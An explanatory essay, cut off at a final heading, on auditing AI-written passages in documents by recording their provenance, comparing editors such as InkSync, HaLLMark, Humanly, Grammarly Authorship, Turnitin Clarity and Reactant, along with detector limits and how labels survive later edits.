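# Auditing AI-generated text in documents through recorded provenance

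## What it means to audit a document by the origin of its text

In a provenance audit, a reviewer uses a record of where a finished document's text came from to find the passages written by a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and then verifies those passages. The writing software has to make that record while the author works. The passages need checking because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and an author can let a false one into a document without noticing.

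For example, a travel agency employee, the author, is writing to a customer about a holiday in Argentina and asks the model built into the text editor for things to do there. The model proposes a sentence that recommends Iguazu Falls as "a gorgeous tourist attraction to swim and take photos". The author clicks "Accept", and the editor records that these characters came from the model. The author then moves the paragraph up, changes "gorgeous" to "spectacular" and rewrites the greeting. The model's text now looks the same as the rest of the email. Later, a colleague, the reviewer, opens the email in a view that highlights the remaining model text. The sentence about the falls is highlighted, except for "spectacular", which the author typed. The reviewer looks up the rules at Iguazu, learns that visitors may not swim there for safety reasons, and marks the sentence as incorrect. The author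 removes it before the email goes to the customer.

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) found the false sentence in an email from a test of InkSync, an experimental text editor with a review view of this kind. The rest of the story is an illustration.

An *accepted edit* is a change that the model proposes and the author allows into the document. The *provenance trace* is the record, made during writing, of where each piece of the text came from. A *span* is a continuous stretch of characters, and *traced text* is the text in the final document that the trace attributes to a model. There is usually less traced text than the author accepted, because authors delete and overwrite some of it. The *reviewer* carries out the audit and may be the author. A *machine-introduced error* is a false or unsuitable statement that entered the document in model-generated text. The swimming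 advice is one example. Another is a model's suggestion of a bike tour for a customer with limited mobility, which is unsuitable even if the tour exists.

### What the finished text can show

Without a trace, the reviewer would have to pick out the model's sentences by their style. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay from September 2026 on the mathematics of AI-text detection, argues that style cannot establish a document's history. The argument starts from a case that favours the detector as much as possible. Every text comes from one of two sources, human or machine, both equally likely, and the detector knows exactly how probable each text is under each source. Its best policy is to name the likelier source. Even so, its average error cannot fall below

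$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\,]$$

where $P_H$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of human and machine texts. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no text in common. At a distance of 0.8 the perfect detector is still wrong one time in ten. The error reaches zero only if no human could ever write anything that the model might write, and a sentence recommending a waterfall is hardly of that kind.

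Useful detectors are still possible within this bound. Schnell cites one, built for a single standardised essay test, that separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. Such results generalise poorly, though. Schnell also describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, even though AI had then helped write them.

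A detector's flags are also less reliable when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. If one essay in a hundred is machine-written, only about 16% of the essays it flags will actually be machine-written. The same problem arises when a detector checks individual sentences in a document and a model wrote very few of them.

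Schnell also objects that a verdict of "human" or "AI" reduces a document's history to one word, when the document may have passed between human and model several times before it was finished. Where that history matters, Schnell recommends preserving evidence while the work is under way, but warns that a valid cryptographic signature on such a record does not prove the record true or complete.

A reviewer needs to know the origin of particular sentences, and detectors do worse on sentences than on whole documents. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every exchange with a model. From the logs they derived what they call a text's genesis, which is effectively a provenance trace. It labels each token (a word or part of one) as human, machine or mixed in origin and records any prompt behind it. The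 362 texts they kept average about 460 words and about 23 switches between human and machine authorship.

They then gave only the finished texts to ten detectors. On whole documents, the commercial detector Pangram reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines the share of machine text a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). On single sentences, its score fell to 0.85 and its false alarms on human text rose from 16% to 34%. GPTZero, also commercial, fell from 0.91 to 0.87, though its sentence scores are slightly low because Dycke and colleagues counted its abstentions as errors. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged more than 99% of the human sentences, which makes them useless for this purpose. When the task was to find only the machine sentences that answer the prompt directly or carry a key idea, both commercial detectors dropped to about 0.44.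 They were not built for that task, but someone checking facts would most want to find those sentences.

A detector infers the origin of text from its wording and works on any text. With a trace, the editor records the origin when text is inserted, and a sentence keeps that mark however human it sounds. But the trace covers only text that passed through the editor.

A watermark is a signal that a model's operator builds into its output, for example by biasing the choice among likely words. The signal is in the text itself, so it needs no separate file. But rewriting weakens it, a single sentence contains few words in which to detect it, and it does not identify the request or the accepted edit that added the sentence to the document.

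Tracked changes in Microsoft Word and the version history in Google Docs organize edits by time and person, so a passage that the author pastes in from a chatbot appears as the author's own insertion. Laban and colleagues contrast such revision histories, which show how a document evolved through its human authors' edits, with InkSync's audit view, which starts from the latest version, identifies the model's text and helps users verify it.

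### What the author remembers

The author was present when the false sentence was added, so an auditor without a trace might ask the author where it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember the origin of ideas and wording. Its 184 participants, all in the United States or Britain, thought up five ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence on each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which gave four combinations. About a week later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, participants had to say whether the idea was their own or came with AI support, and then do the same for the wording. Only 18 participants had guessed that the second session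 would be about memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the text | Idea attributed correctly | Text attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant the words, participants mostly mistook the idea for their own, doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A trace would not prevent this mistake, because when an author reads a claim in a chat window and types it out themselves, the trace records only the typing.

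The last column matters more for an audit. An author who marked up a document from memory after a week would miss about a fifth of the sentences in which the chatbot had worded the author's idea, and would wrongly mark about a fifth of the self-written sentences that rested on a chatbot's idea. Confidence is a poor guide to which attributions are wrong. In the mixed conditions, participants rated their certainty about the source of an idea at around 80 out of 100, and they were no surer when they were right than when they were wrong. They were slightly surer about the source of the wording when they were right.

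These were single sentences from one session, and nobody could look at the old chats. Real authors often can, but they are then already using the chats as a crude trace. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure cannot rely on memory and may need the system to keep logs.

Some authors remember which text AI generated but prefer not to say. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working American adults for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier.

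### How much model text goes through unchecked

A later audit would find little if writers checked every AI suggestion before accepting it. Before building InkSync, Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 American knowledge workers about their habits. Four in five used a chatbot for help with writing. When it returned a new version of a document, most worked parts of it into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they copied it verbatim. About 60% checked the information it introduced with an outside tool such as a search engine. The 2023 sample was small and recruited through an online messaging platform, and the researchers caution that the findings may not generalise.

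A larger and more representative survey from July 2026, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), suggests that light editing is the norm. It surveyed 1,106 employed adults and found that workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including only 6% with no change at all. The two surveys do not show a trend, because Epoch AI counted outputs across ten kinds of work, including data analysis and software design, while the older survey counted people who edit documents. Light editing also doesn't imply careless reading, since someone may check a paragraph thoroughly and find nothing to change.

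The newer evidence on whether people check AI output is thinner. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a commercial survey of more than 1,000 American workers, 35% said that they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* instead studied behaviour in anonymised conversations with AI. When the model produced an artifact such as a document or an app, users questioned its reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often than in other conversations. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* adds that they also checked facts 3.7 points less often. These differences are small and correlational, and chat logs don't show checks that users made elsewhere. Their direction is still unwelcome, because false sentences are hardest to spot in a polished document.

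### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

A trace can help establish who wrote a text, which a university or publisher may want to know. It can also help in checking whether the text is true, but that is a separate question. Schnell's essay, for example, discloses in its closing pages that a model proposed early structures and drafted portions of the text, and that Schnell rewrote most sections and corrected mathematical errors. A reader who knows this has learned a good deal about who wrote the essay, but still has to work through the equations to find out whether they are correct.

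The two purposes also give different weight to the same edit. When a model rewrites a paragraph in a more formal tone, it supplies most of the words but perhaps no new facts. If it changes a departure time from 8:15 to 9:15, the single changed digit hardly matters for authorship but can make the customer miss the flight. An author suspected of cheating also has a reason to falsify the trace, while the travel agent and the colleague both want the email to be right.

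A provenance audit is meant to find errors, and the trace only shows the reviewer where to look. Machine-generated sentences are often correct, and authors also make mistakes of their own. *Trace coverage* is the share of all errors in a document that lie in traced text. The *catch rate* is the share of errors that a review marks as wrong, and it means little unless the reviewer states whether it is a share of machine-introduced errors or of all errors. Suppose the email to the customer contains five errors, three in traced text and two that the author typed unaided. Trace coverage is then 60%. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted passages and recognises two of the three errors there has caught 67% of the machine-introduced errors and 40% of all errors. Even by recognising all three, the reviewer would catch only 60% of all errors.

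## Recording machine-generated text as it enters a document

The writing software limits trace coverage before review begins, because an error in model text counts as covered only if the software recorded where that text came from. Model text can enter a document when the author accepts a suggestion, copies from a chat panel inside the editor, pastes from another program, or lets an agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) rewrite the file. These routes leave different evidence, and some leave none.

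### Accepted suggestions

Accepted suggestions are the easiest to record, because the editor makes the change itself. In InkSync, the model has to write each suggestion as a small structured instruction that the editor can carry out. Laban and colleagues illustrate the format with a typing correction:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| original_text | Lets plan a trip too Paris. | The wording to replace, exactly as it stands in the draft |
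| replace_text | Let's plan a trip to Paris. | The wording that takes its place if the author accepts |
| component | marker_TYPO | The part of InkSync that made the suggestion |
| replace_all | 0 | Whether to suggest the change wherever the original wording occurs (1) or only at its first occurrence (0) |
| new_info | 0 | Whether the edit adds information to the document (1) or not (0) |

InkSync discards a suggested edit if the original wording is not in the draft. Otherwise, when the author clicks "Accept", the editor replaces the original wording with the suggested wording. At that point it has access to both wordings and to which component proposed the change. The component matters because InkSync's markers run in the background and suggest edits nobody asked for, while its chat responds to requests. The edit format has no field for the request.

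The last field is the *new-information flag*, which records whether a proposed edit adds facts not already in the document. The model that writes the edit also sets the flag, and it did so accurately in a small manual check.

Laban and colleagues told the model to avoid rewriting a whole paragraph or document in one edit, because small edits give the author finer control. Small edits also make a better trace. Suppose the travel agent's email to the customer is 200 words long, and the model corrects two typing errors and adds the sentence about Iguazu Falls. If the model returns these changes as three edits, the editor can mark only the new sentence and the two corrections. If it returns the whole email as a single edit, most of the replacement text is the agent's own, and the editor has to either mark all of it as model text or compare the two drafts to find what changed. The new-information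 flag would also apply to the whole email, so the reviewer would not know which sentence contained the new fact.

Edits can also be too small. An author who sees only "too" changed to "to" may not know what the correction is for, so InkSync prompts the model to include some surrounding words. The replacement text in the Paris example therefore repeats "plan a trip", which the author wrote. Even with small edits, the editor has to compare the old and new wording to separate the model's words from the author's.

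Accepting an edit doesn't prove that the author read it. In InkSync's user studies, a single chat request produced up to 14 suggestions, and an "Accept All" button lets the author accept them all at once. The author can also keep typing while the model works, so the text a suggestion was meant to replace may be gone by the time the suggestion arrives. InkSync's revision history marks such suggestions as "implicitly dismissed", although the author never decided against them.

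This method misses some text even inside the editor. InkSync's chat returns plain-text answers as well as edits, and the editor doesn't highlight a fact that the author retypes from one of those answers.

Other editors let writers accept part of a suggestion or change it first. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people an editor that shows one suggested sentence at a time in grey. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion up to the next punctuation mark, and the accepted words turn black like the rest of the draft. The editor logs the inserted text, and the researchers used this log to estimate that accepted suggestions made up 28–30% of the final drafts written with AI help. Half of the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing, and they used about five percentage points more AI text. The adapted suggestions often matched their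 tone and rhythm, which would make the AI text harder to recognise later without the log.

*TreeWriter* (2026), a tool for long documents, lets authors rewrite an AI suggestion before accepting it and archives each accepted revision in the version history with a descriptive label. A trace of such an edit needs both the model's proposal and the accepted wording. Without the proposal, an auditor would attribute the author's changes, including any errors, to the model.

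### Copying from a chat panel

Many writers prefer to ask a chatbot for text and paste in the parts they like. If the chat panel is part of the editor, the software can recognise the pasted text and link it to the request. *The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that does this, called HaLLMark, which places a text editor beside a panel for GPT-4. It keeps each prompt with its response on a card. When the writer copies from a card into the document, HaLLMark highlights the pasted words as AI-written and links them to the prompt. Clicking the words later shows the prompt again.

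The prompt can help a reviewer decide what to check. If the travel agent had asked only for "outdoor activities near the hotel", a reviewer could see that the prompt didn't mention the customer's limited mobility and would check the suggested bike tour more carefully.

HaLLMark also sorts prompts into requests to edit existing text and requests to generate new text, because many publishing policies treat the two differently. This step also relies on GPT-4, which is instructed to label each prompt "Edit" or "Generate" and to count paraphrasing and grammar checks as editing. GPT-4 labelled 96% of 150 test prompts correctly. Two of the researchers wrote and labelled those prompts and tried to make them difficult, but the result doesn't show how well the method handles prompts from ordinary users.

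Another weakness for fact-checkers is that the category describes only the request, not the response. "Make this paragraph more persuasive" is a request to edit, but the model may respond by adding a statistic. InkSync's new-information flag is better suited to finding such additions because it applies to the proposed change itself.

A writer may also take an idea from a response without copying any of it, or may rewrite a pasted passage, which HaLLMark then counts as the writer's own. HaLLMark offers a third label, "AI-influenced", for these cases. Hoque and colleagues tried to apply it automatically with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and with OpenAI's detector for AI-written text. The writing experts on their team found both methods too unreliable, so writers have to apply the label by hand. Their labelling depends on their judgement at the time and, if they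 put it off, on the kind of memory that proved unreliable in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment.

Writers can also delete any of HaLLMark's labels. Hoque and colleagues allowed this because they wanted the tool to help writers follow policies, not police them. This does little harm when author and reviewer both want an accurate email, but a university investigating a student could not rely on the record.

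### Logging all activity in the editor

Some systems record the whole writing session, including typing, deletions and pastes. Humanly, a web-based writing environment that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLY*, described in July 2026, has one of the most detailed logs. It shows reviewers 27 kinds of activity:

| Category | Number | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 5 | Typing, deletion, replacement, line breaks, blank lines |
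| Clipboard and formatting | 4 | Paste, copy, cut, formatting changes |
| Workspace | 5 | Leaving and returning to the page, entering and leaving the editor, selecting text |
| AI assistance | 8 | Chat, four quick actions (such as "Simplify"), direct insertion of AI text, copying from the chat, pasting a chat response |
| Warning patterns | 5 | Rapid growth of text, untracked text source, frequent exits, blocked copying or pasting, refused chat requests |

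Humanly's log distinguishes among text that the built-in assistant inserted, chat responses that the writer pasted, and ordinary pastes. Humanly computes the warning patterns from the other logged events and the task's rules. Whoever sets the task can switch the assistant off, limit it to polishing, or block pasting altogether. At the end, Humanly can put the log, a replay, and the rules into a signed certificate.

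The log shows that the writer left the document and came back, but not which website, program or device they used in between. Zhu and colleagues state that a writer can copy out a chatbot's answer by hand or dictate it, and that a certificate cannot rule out such help.

Zhu and colleagues try to catch one kind of disguised typing, in which an agent operates the keyboard in the writer's place. Their detector, which looks at typing rhythm and editing behaviour, flagged 85% of 20 agent-operated sessions and none of 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, the result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 16%. They did not test the detector on people copying out a chatbot's text, whose keystrokes are human.

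Grammarly Authorship runs inside Microsoft Word and Google Docs, where most people write. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the tool records typing and, with the user's permission, reads the latest item on the clipboard. When the user pastes text, it can classify the source as a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, an ordinary website or unidentified. The user has to switch tracking on, and only paid plans name the AI source.

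Grammarly's tool keeps the origin of text copied from the ChatGPT desktop app into Word, but in Google Docs it labels the same text "Copied from an unknown source", as it does anything from a private browsing window. The data stays on one device, so if the author continues the document on another computer, everything written earlier becomes "Unknown". In Word, the history may become unreliable after 20 pages. Grammarly also warns that the tool can miss very fast typing and may not recognise a new AI product.

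Software can record an event correctly and still give it a misleading label. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) describes how, until late that year, a user could paste in AI text, run it through Grammarly's own "Humanize" tool and get a report that labelled it "Typed by a Human", though a subheading identified it as rephrased by Grammarly's AI. After Plagiarism Today criticised this, Grammarly moved such text to a category for AI-generated or AI-rephrased text. In December 2025, text that Google's Gemini generated directly in a Google Doc still counted as "Unknown", since nobody had typed or pasted it.

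Turnitin Clarity is a separate writing space for student assignments. According to Turnitin's instructor guide, Clarity's Writing Report labels text pasted from its own AI chat "Turnitin AI". Text pasted from an outside chatbot is labeled "No source detected", unless the institution also pays for AI detection. With detection, the report estimates how much of the pasted text is AI-generated, but only for blocks of 300 words or more. Clarity therefore records the origin of text from its own assistant but relies on style to identify other AI text, which has the same weaknesses as any style detector.

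The report also records whether each paste stayed unchanged until submission. It raises a flag when pasted words make up more than 50% of the final word count, or more than 40% of all words added during writing. These thresholds may help a teacher who suspects that a student wrote little of an essay, but they don't help find errors, since one pasted sentence with a wrong date falls far below both.

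Clarity also leaves some machine-generated text unlabeled inside its own editor. According to Turnitin's guide to the AI tools, instructors receive the full chat history, but accepted grammar and spelling suggestions appear as regular writing. Clarity could presumably label the grammar suggestions, since a language model produces them and Clarity applies them. Few will alter a fact, though a change of tense can turn a planned event into one that has already happened.

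### Agents that edit files directly

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex read and rewrite files on the author's computer. The author may never paste anything or click "Accept", so an editor that records only those events would miss the agent's changes. Some agents save a copy of the file with each prompt. But a single prompt may ask the agent to fix the grammar, add a citation and shorten the paragraph, and comparing consecutive copies does not show which request changed which words.

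*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, September 2026) proposes recording each request separately. Its system, Reactant, is an add-on for AI agents. The writer types a short tag next to a passage, naming an operation and, if needed, an instruction, such as "edit: shorten". The writer then starts the agent, which handles the tags one at a time in document order.

For each tag, Reactant first compares the file with the last version it saved. If they differ, Reactant saves the difference as an *unrecorded change*, a change between two saved versions whose origin cannot be determined from the trace. (Xiao calls it "unbound".) Next, the agent carries out the tag's one request on a working copy and submits a list of the stretches of text it added, deleted or reworded. Reactant checks that these edits turn the old version into the new one. It then stores the exact request, both versions, the list of edits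 and, where available, the name of the model. If the author edited the file while the agent was working, Reactant does not install the result.

Xiao calls each such unit a transaction. The check shows that the agent's list fits the two versions, but not that the agent understood the request or that the new text is true.

A transaction includes every file that the request changed. This helped one of three researchers who used Reactant for four months. The researcher was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, looked up the passage's history, and found that a vague instruction from the student had led the agent to change content in another file as well. Xiao presents such accounts as examples of use and has not compared Reactant with other tools.

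Xiao also wrote the paper with Reactant. The recorded history of the paper's introduction contains 62 versions: the starting text, 38 from recorded requests (18 general edits, 8 rounds of proofreading and 12 others), and 23 from unrecorded changes. More than a third of the versions therefore have no recorded request, even though Xiao developed the system and was writing about this problem. Many of the 23 may be Xiao's own typing. The count also doesn't measure how much text changed, because a version can differ from the previous one by a comma or a page.

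### Text from outside the recorded routes

All these systems lose track of model text that arrives by a route they don't record, but they label it differently:

| System | Model text it can identify | Text pasted from an outside chatbot | Chatbot text retyped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkSync | Accepted edits | Not highlighted | Not highlighted |
| HaLLMark | Text copied from its chat panel | The writer's own, unless the writer labels it | The writer's own, unless the writer labels it |
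| Humanly | Text from its built-in assistant | A paste | Typing |
| Grammarly Authorship | Text from AI sources it recognises, and its own AI rephrasing | AI-generated, or copied from an unknown source | Typed by a human |
| Turnitin Clarity | Text pasted from its own AI chat | A paste without a source, or an estimate from style | Regular writing |
| Reactant | Changes made by recorded requests | Unrecorded change | Unrecorded change |

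The last column is the hardest to improve. A label such as "Typed by a Human" correctly describes the keystrokes, but it misleads a reviewer who takes it to mean that the author also supplied the facts. Suppose the travel agent asks a chatbot on their phone for a museum's opening hours and types the answer into the email. The hours may be wrong, and they will appear in text that seems to need no special check. Blocking pastes, as Humanly allows, would not help, because the obvious alternative is to retype the text.

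This is probably common, because many workers in Laban and colleagues' survey merged chatbot drafts into their own by hand. A good built-in assistant may reduce the need for outside chatbots, but none of these studies measured how much model text still came from outside the editor.

Reactant's neutral label avoids presenting model text as human. But the label applies equally to an hour of honest typing and a page pasted from ChatGPT, so a reviewer checking every unrecorded change might have to read most of the document. An editor that logs pastes could separate the two. Combining such a log with Reactant's record of requests would leave fewer unrecorded changes, and these would be mostly typed text.

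### More than "AI" or "human"

Even where the software identifies model text correctly, the label "AI" covers different cases. A model may have corrected the spelling of a paragraph or invented all of it, and a specialist may or may not have checked it since. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, April 2026) suggests describing each document, section or paragraph on three scales. Form describes what happened to the wording of an existing text, Generation describes how the text was produced, and Evaluation describes how it was reviewed.

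| Level | Form | Generation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No changes | Human author without AI | No review |
| 1 | Spelling and punctuation | AI completion of words or phrases | Automated tools only |
| 2 | Grammar | Simple prompt | Partial human review |
| 3 | Local changes of style | Detailed prompt | Full human review |
| 4 | Reorganised argument or structure | Longer conversation with the AI | Several stages or independent checks |
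| 5 | – | Designed process with several steps | – |

A paragraph that a model wrote from a simple prompt and an editor then read in full would be rated F0, G2, E3. Without any review, it would be rated F0, G2, E0. A reviewer with little time should start with the unreviewed paragraph, but a plain "AI" label would not distinguish the two. Three optional scales describe why the author used AI, who controlled the process, and how well others can reconstruct it. Xexéo rates the proposal's own text as restructured throughout, generated in a long conversation, and fully reviewed by a human.

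Software could fill in some of this. HaLLMark's log would show whether a passage came from one prompt or many, and comparing versions would show how much the wording changed. Evaluation is harder, because a keystroke log looks the same whether the author read a paragraph carefully and found nothing to correct or never looked at it. Authors would therefore have to state, paragraph by paragraph, that they checked the text. Xexéo expects more scales to bring fatigue, inconsistency and false precision, and so makes only three standard. The proposal includes no test of whether two people would choose the same levels for the same text.

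The three standard scales also don't show whether a fact is new, which an audit for errors needs. A changed departure time, for example, ranks low on Form, which measures how far the wording and structure changed. InkSync's flag does show that a fact is new, so a record made for fact-checking would benefit from combining the flag with the review level and the original request.

### How recording changes the writing

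Visible records can change what people write. Hoque and colleagues asked 13 published creative writers to write two short stories, one in HaLLMark and one in a plain editor with a ChatGPT-like panel. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the order of the two tools varied. On average, AI-written text made up 13.66% of the stories written in the plain editor (95% confidence interval 6.30 to 19.76) and 3.48% of those written in HaLLMark (1.23 to 5.26), which displayed the percentage as they wrote.

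The writers sent about as many prompts with HaLLMark as without it, and most of those prompts asked for new text, but they left less of the AI text in its original wording. One writer said that watching the highlighting and the percentage encouraged them to modify the machine's text. Since HaLLMark stops counting words as AI-written once the writer changes them, the lower figure may partly reflect rewording. This hardly matters in a short story, but in the travel agent's email, a reworded sentence could still recommend swimming at Iguazu Falls and no longer be highlighted. Writers marked a further 2.99% of the HaLLMark stories as AI-influenced, but the plain editor had no such label, so this figure can't be compared between the two editors.

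The study was small, and the conditions may have strengthened the effect. Hoque and colleagues recruited the writers through university writing and literature departments, had them read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing beforehand, and watched them for only 20 minutes per story. Fiction writers also have particular reasons to want the words to be their own. Office workers who send thirty emails a day may soon ignore a percentage on the screen.

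Being recorded can also make writers uncomfortable. Two of the 13 thought that HaLLMark could make some writers nervous about seeming to overuse AI. In Zhu and colleagues' survey of Humanly, 30 writers gave it an average of 3.73 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, while 30 people who only inspected certificates rated its fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36. Some of the writers were uneasy about such detailed recording. An uneasy writer can draft in another program and paste in the finished text, leaving the log with one large paste and no history of how the text was produced.

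## Following machine-generated text through later edits

An author may cut, split, move or reword the model's text before a reviewer opens the finished document. The editing software records the text's origin when it is inserted, but the reviewer needs that origin marked in the final version. The software therefore has to carry the marks through every edit, and each method of doing so loses some of them.

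### How InkSync carries its labels forward

Accepted text may not stay in one piece, since the author can type a few words into the middle of it. Laban and colleagues therefore designed InkSync to follow single characters, in four steps:

1. When the author accepts a suggestion, InkSync labels every character it inserts as machine-generated and links the character to that particular edit. Characters that the author types count as the author's.
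2. InkSync saves the document periodically.
3. At each save, it compares the new version with the previous one, works out where each labelled character has gone, and moves the label there.
4. When a reviewer opens the audit view, InkSync merges neighbouring labelled characters into spans and matches each span to the edit it came from.

The comparison in step 3 needs an *alignment*, a matching of the characters in the old version with those in the new one. InkSync finds it with the Levenshtein algorithm, which computes the *edit distance* between two texts: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the edit distance between the first $i$ characters of the old text and the first $j$ characters of the new one. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and otherwise

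$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c(i,j)\,\}$$

where $c(i,j)$ is 0 if the old text's character $i$ is the same as the new text's character $j$, and 1 if it is different. The three options are to delete the old character, to insert the new one, or to pair the two. The algorithm fills in a table of these values and then retraces the cheapest route through it. Where that route pairs two identical characters, the old character's label passes to the new one. Laban and colleagues don't specify what happens to a label when one character replaces another. The example below assumes that the new character gets none.

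For texts of $n$ and $m$ characters, the table has about $n \times m$ entries. A 200-word email has some 1,200 characters, so comparing two versions takes about 1.4 million entries, which a computer fills in almost at once. A 10,000-word report would need about 3.6 billion entries at every save. Faster methods exist for versions that differ little, as successive versions do when saves are frequent. Their running time grows with $n + k^2$, where $k$ is the edit distance, so comparing two versions of the report that differ by 50 characters takes on the order of 60,000 steps.

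### One sentence through three edits

Suppose the model adds the sentence "Entry costs €12" to the travel agent's email, in a paragraph about a museum that is in fact free. The author then makes three changes by hand, and InkSync saves the document after each one. Bold type shows the labelled characters. The counts include spaces but not the full stop.

| Change | Text after the change | Edit distance from the previous text | Characters with a label |
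|---|---|---|---|
| Model's sentence accepted | **Entry costs €12** | – | 15 of 15 |
| Word inserted | **Entry** now **costs €12** | 4 | 15 of 19 |
| Number changed | **Entry** now **costs €1**5 | 1 | 14 of 19 |
| Sentence retyped | Visi**t**o**r**s pay fif**t**een euros | 20 | 5 of 26 |

All 15 original characters keep their labels after the word is inserted. The insertion splits the model's text into two pieces, but both still link to the same edit. The alignment doesn't determine which of the two spaces around "now" is the original, since either choice requires four insertions. Changing the number removes one more label, but a reviewer can still find the sentence from the marks around the "5".

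Retyping the sentence removes almost all of its labels. The alignment with the fewest edits pairs only six characters: the "t" and "r" of "Entry" with those in "Visitors", the "t" of "costs" with the one in "fifteen", and three spaces. The author had typed one of those spaces, so five labels remain. The surviving letters match by chance and have nothing to do with the price. The false claim that visitors must pay remains, and no label marks it.

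A paraphrase can also remove every label from a claim. "€12" and "twelve euros" have no character in common.

Whether the reviewer sees the stray letters depends on how the software turns labelled characters into marks. If it ignores very short spans, the retyped sentence looks entirely human. If it marks every word that contains a labelled character, the reviewer sees "Visitors" and "fifteen" marked as AI text. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) uses the second rule to label words in its test documents. The rule does no harm there, because the benchmark's software wraps each sentence in markers before a model rewrites it and keeps the markers in the result. Every AI span is therefore a whole rewritten sentence, and the software doesn't need to align anything. An editor could keep such markers around accepted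 text too, but it would still need a rule for what the author types between them.

Whether labels survive also depends on when InkSync saves. If it saves after the author deletes the old sentence but before they add the new one, the labelled characters have nothing to match and all labels disappear. If the author deletes the sentence and retypes it word for word between two saves, the saved versions are identical and every label stays.

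The model may also do the rewording. Suppose the author asks InkSync's chat to make the sentence friendlier and accepts "Visitors pay just €12". InkSync labels the new text as machine-generated, but links it to the second edit. Since the price is already in the document, the model should set the new-information flag to 0. The audit view would then show the price in grey, the colour for edits without new information, although a model had invented it one edit earlier. To prevent this, the software would have to keep the link between the two edits or carry the flag over from the old wording to the new.

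### Moved text

The pairs in an alignment never cross. If old character $i$ pairs with new character $j$, and old character $k$ pairs with new character $l$, then $i<k$ implies $j<l$. When the author moves a passage past other text, the alignment can therefore keep only one of the two in place, and every character of the other counts as deleted in one spot and inserted in another. Deleting and reinserting a moved passage of $a$ characters takes about $2a$ edits, and doing the same to the $b$ characters it passed takes about $2b$, so the alignment with the fewest edits deletes and reinserts the shorter of the two.

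In the email about Argentina, the author moved the paragraph with the swimming advice further up. The paragraph keeps its labels if it is longer than the text it moved past. But if the author moves an 80-character sentence above a 400-character paragraph, the sentence loses its labels, except where characters match by chance, even though its wording is unchanged.

Wikipedia researchers had to trace text through later edits long before AI writing tools existed. Wikipedia stores the full text of every revision, and its editors often move passages or restore deleted ones. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016) notes that an editor who moves someone else's sentence should get no credit for writing it. The paper identifies the original author of each word with an algorithm called WikiWho, which reached 95% precision on a set of Wikipedia articles with known authorship.

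*TokTrack* (2017) explains that WikiWho splits a revision into paragraphs and sentences, looks for identical ones, and runs an ordinary text comparison only where it finds no match. An unchanged sentence therefore keeps its origin wherever an editor moves it. *TokTrack* also describes a rival method that searches all previous revisions for recurring sequences of words and can recognise a passage that an editor restores only in part.

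*WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) follows sentences through the whole history of the French Wikipedia, about 153.6 million revisions. Each sentence keeps the same identifier throughout, and the dataset separates sentences that were only moved from those that were moved and reworded. InkSync could borrow this approach by matching whole sentences first and comparing characters only in what remains. That would preserve the provenance of the moved sentence in the email, but it wouldn't help with "Visitors pay fifteen euros", which shares no words with the sentence it replaced.

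Researchers and programmers often keep their documents in Git, a version-control program that stores successive versions of files. Git's "blame" command labels each line with the revision that last modified it, according to Git's manual. Many writers keep a whole paragraph on one line, so correcting a comma assigns the entire paragraph to the latest revision. The command also gives no information about deleted or replaced lines.

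Git blame can also misattribute text that has been moved. If a file contains block A followed by block B and the author swaps them, blame typically traces B to the older revision and treats A as new. Git has an option that makes extra passes to find moved blocks, but by default it ignores matches with fewer than 20 letters and digits, so a line like "Entry costs €12", which has 12, is too short to match on its own. Like Word's tracked changes, blame shows who saved a passage but not whether a chatbot wrote it.

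### Saving every keystroke

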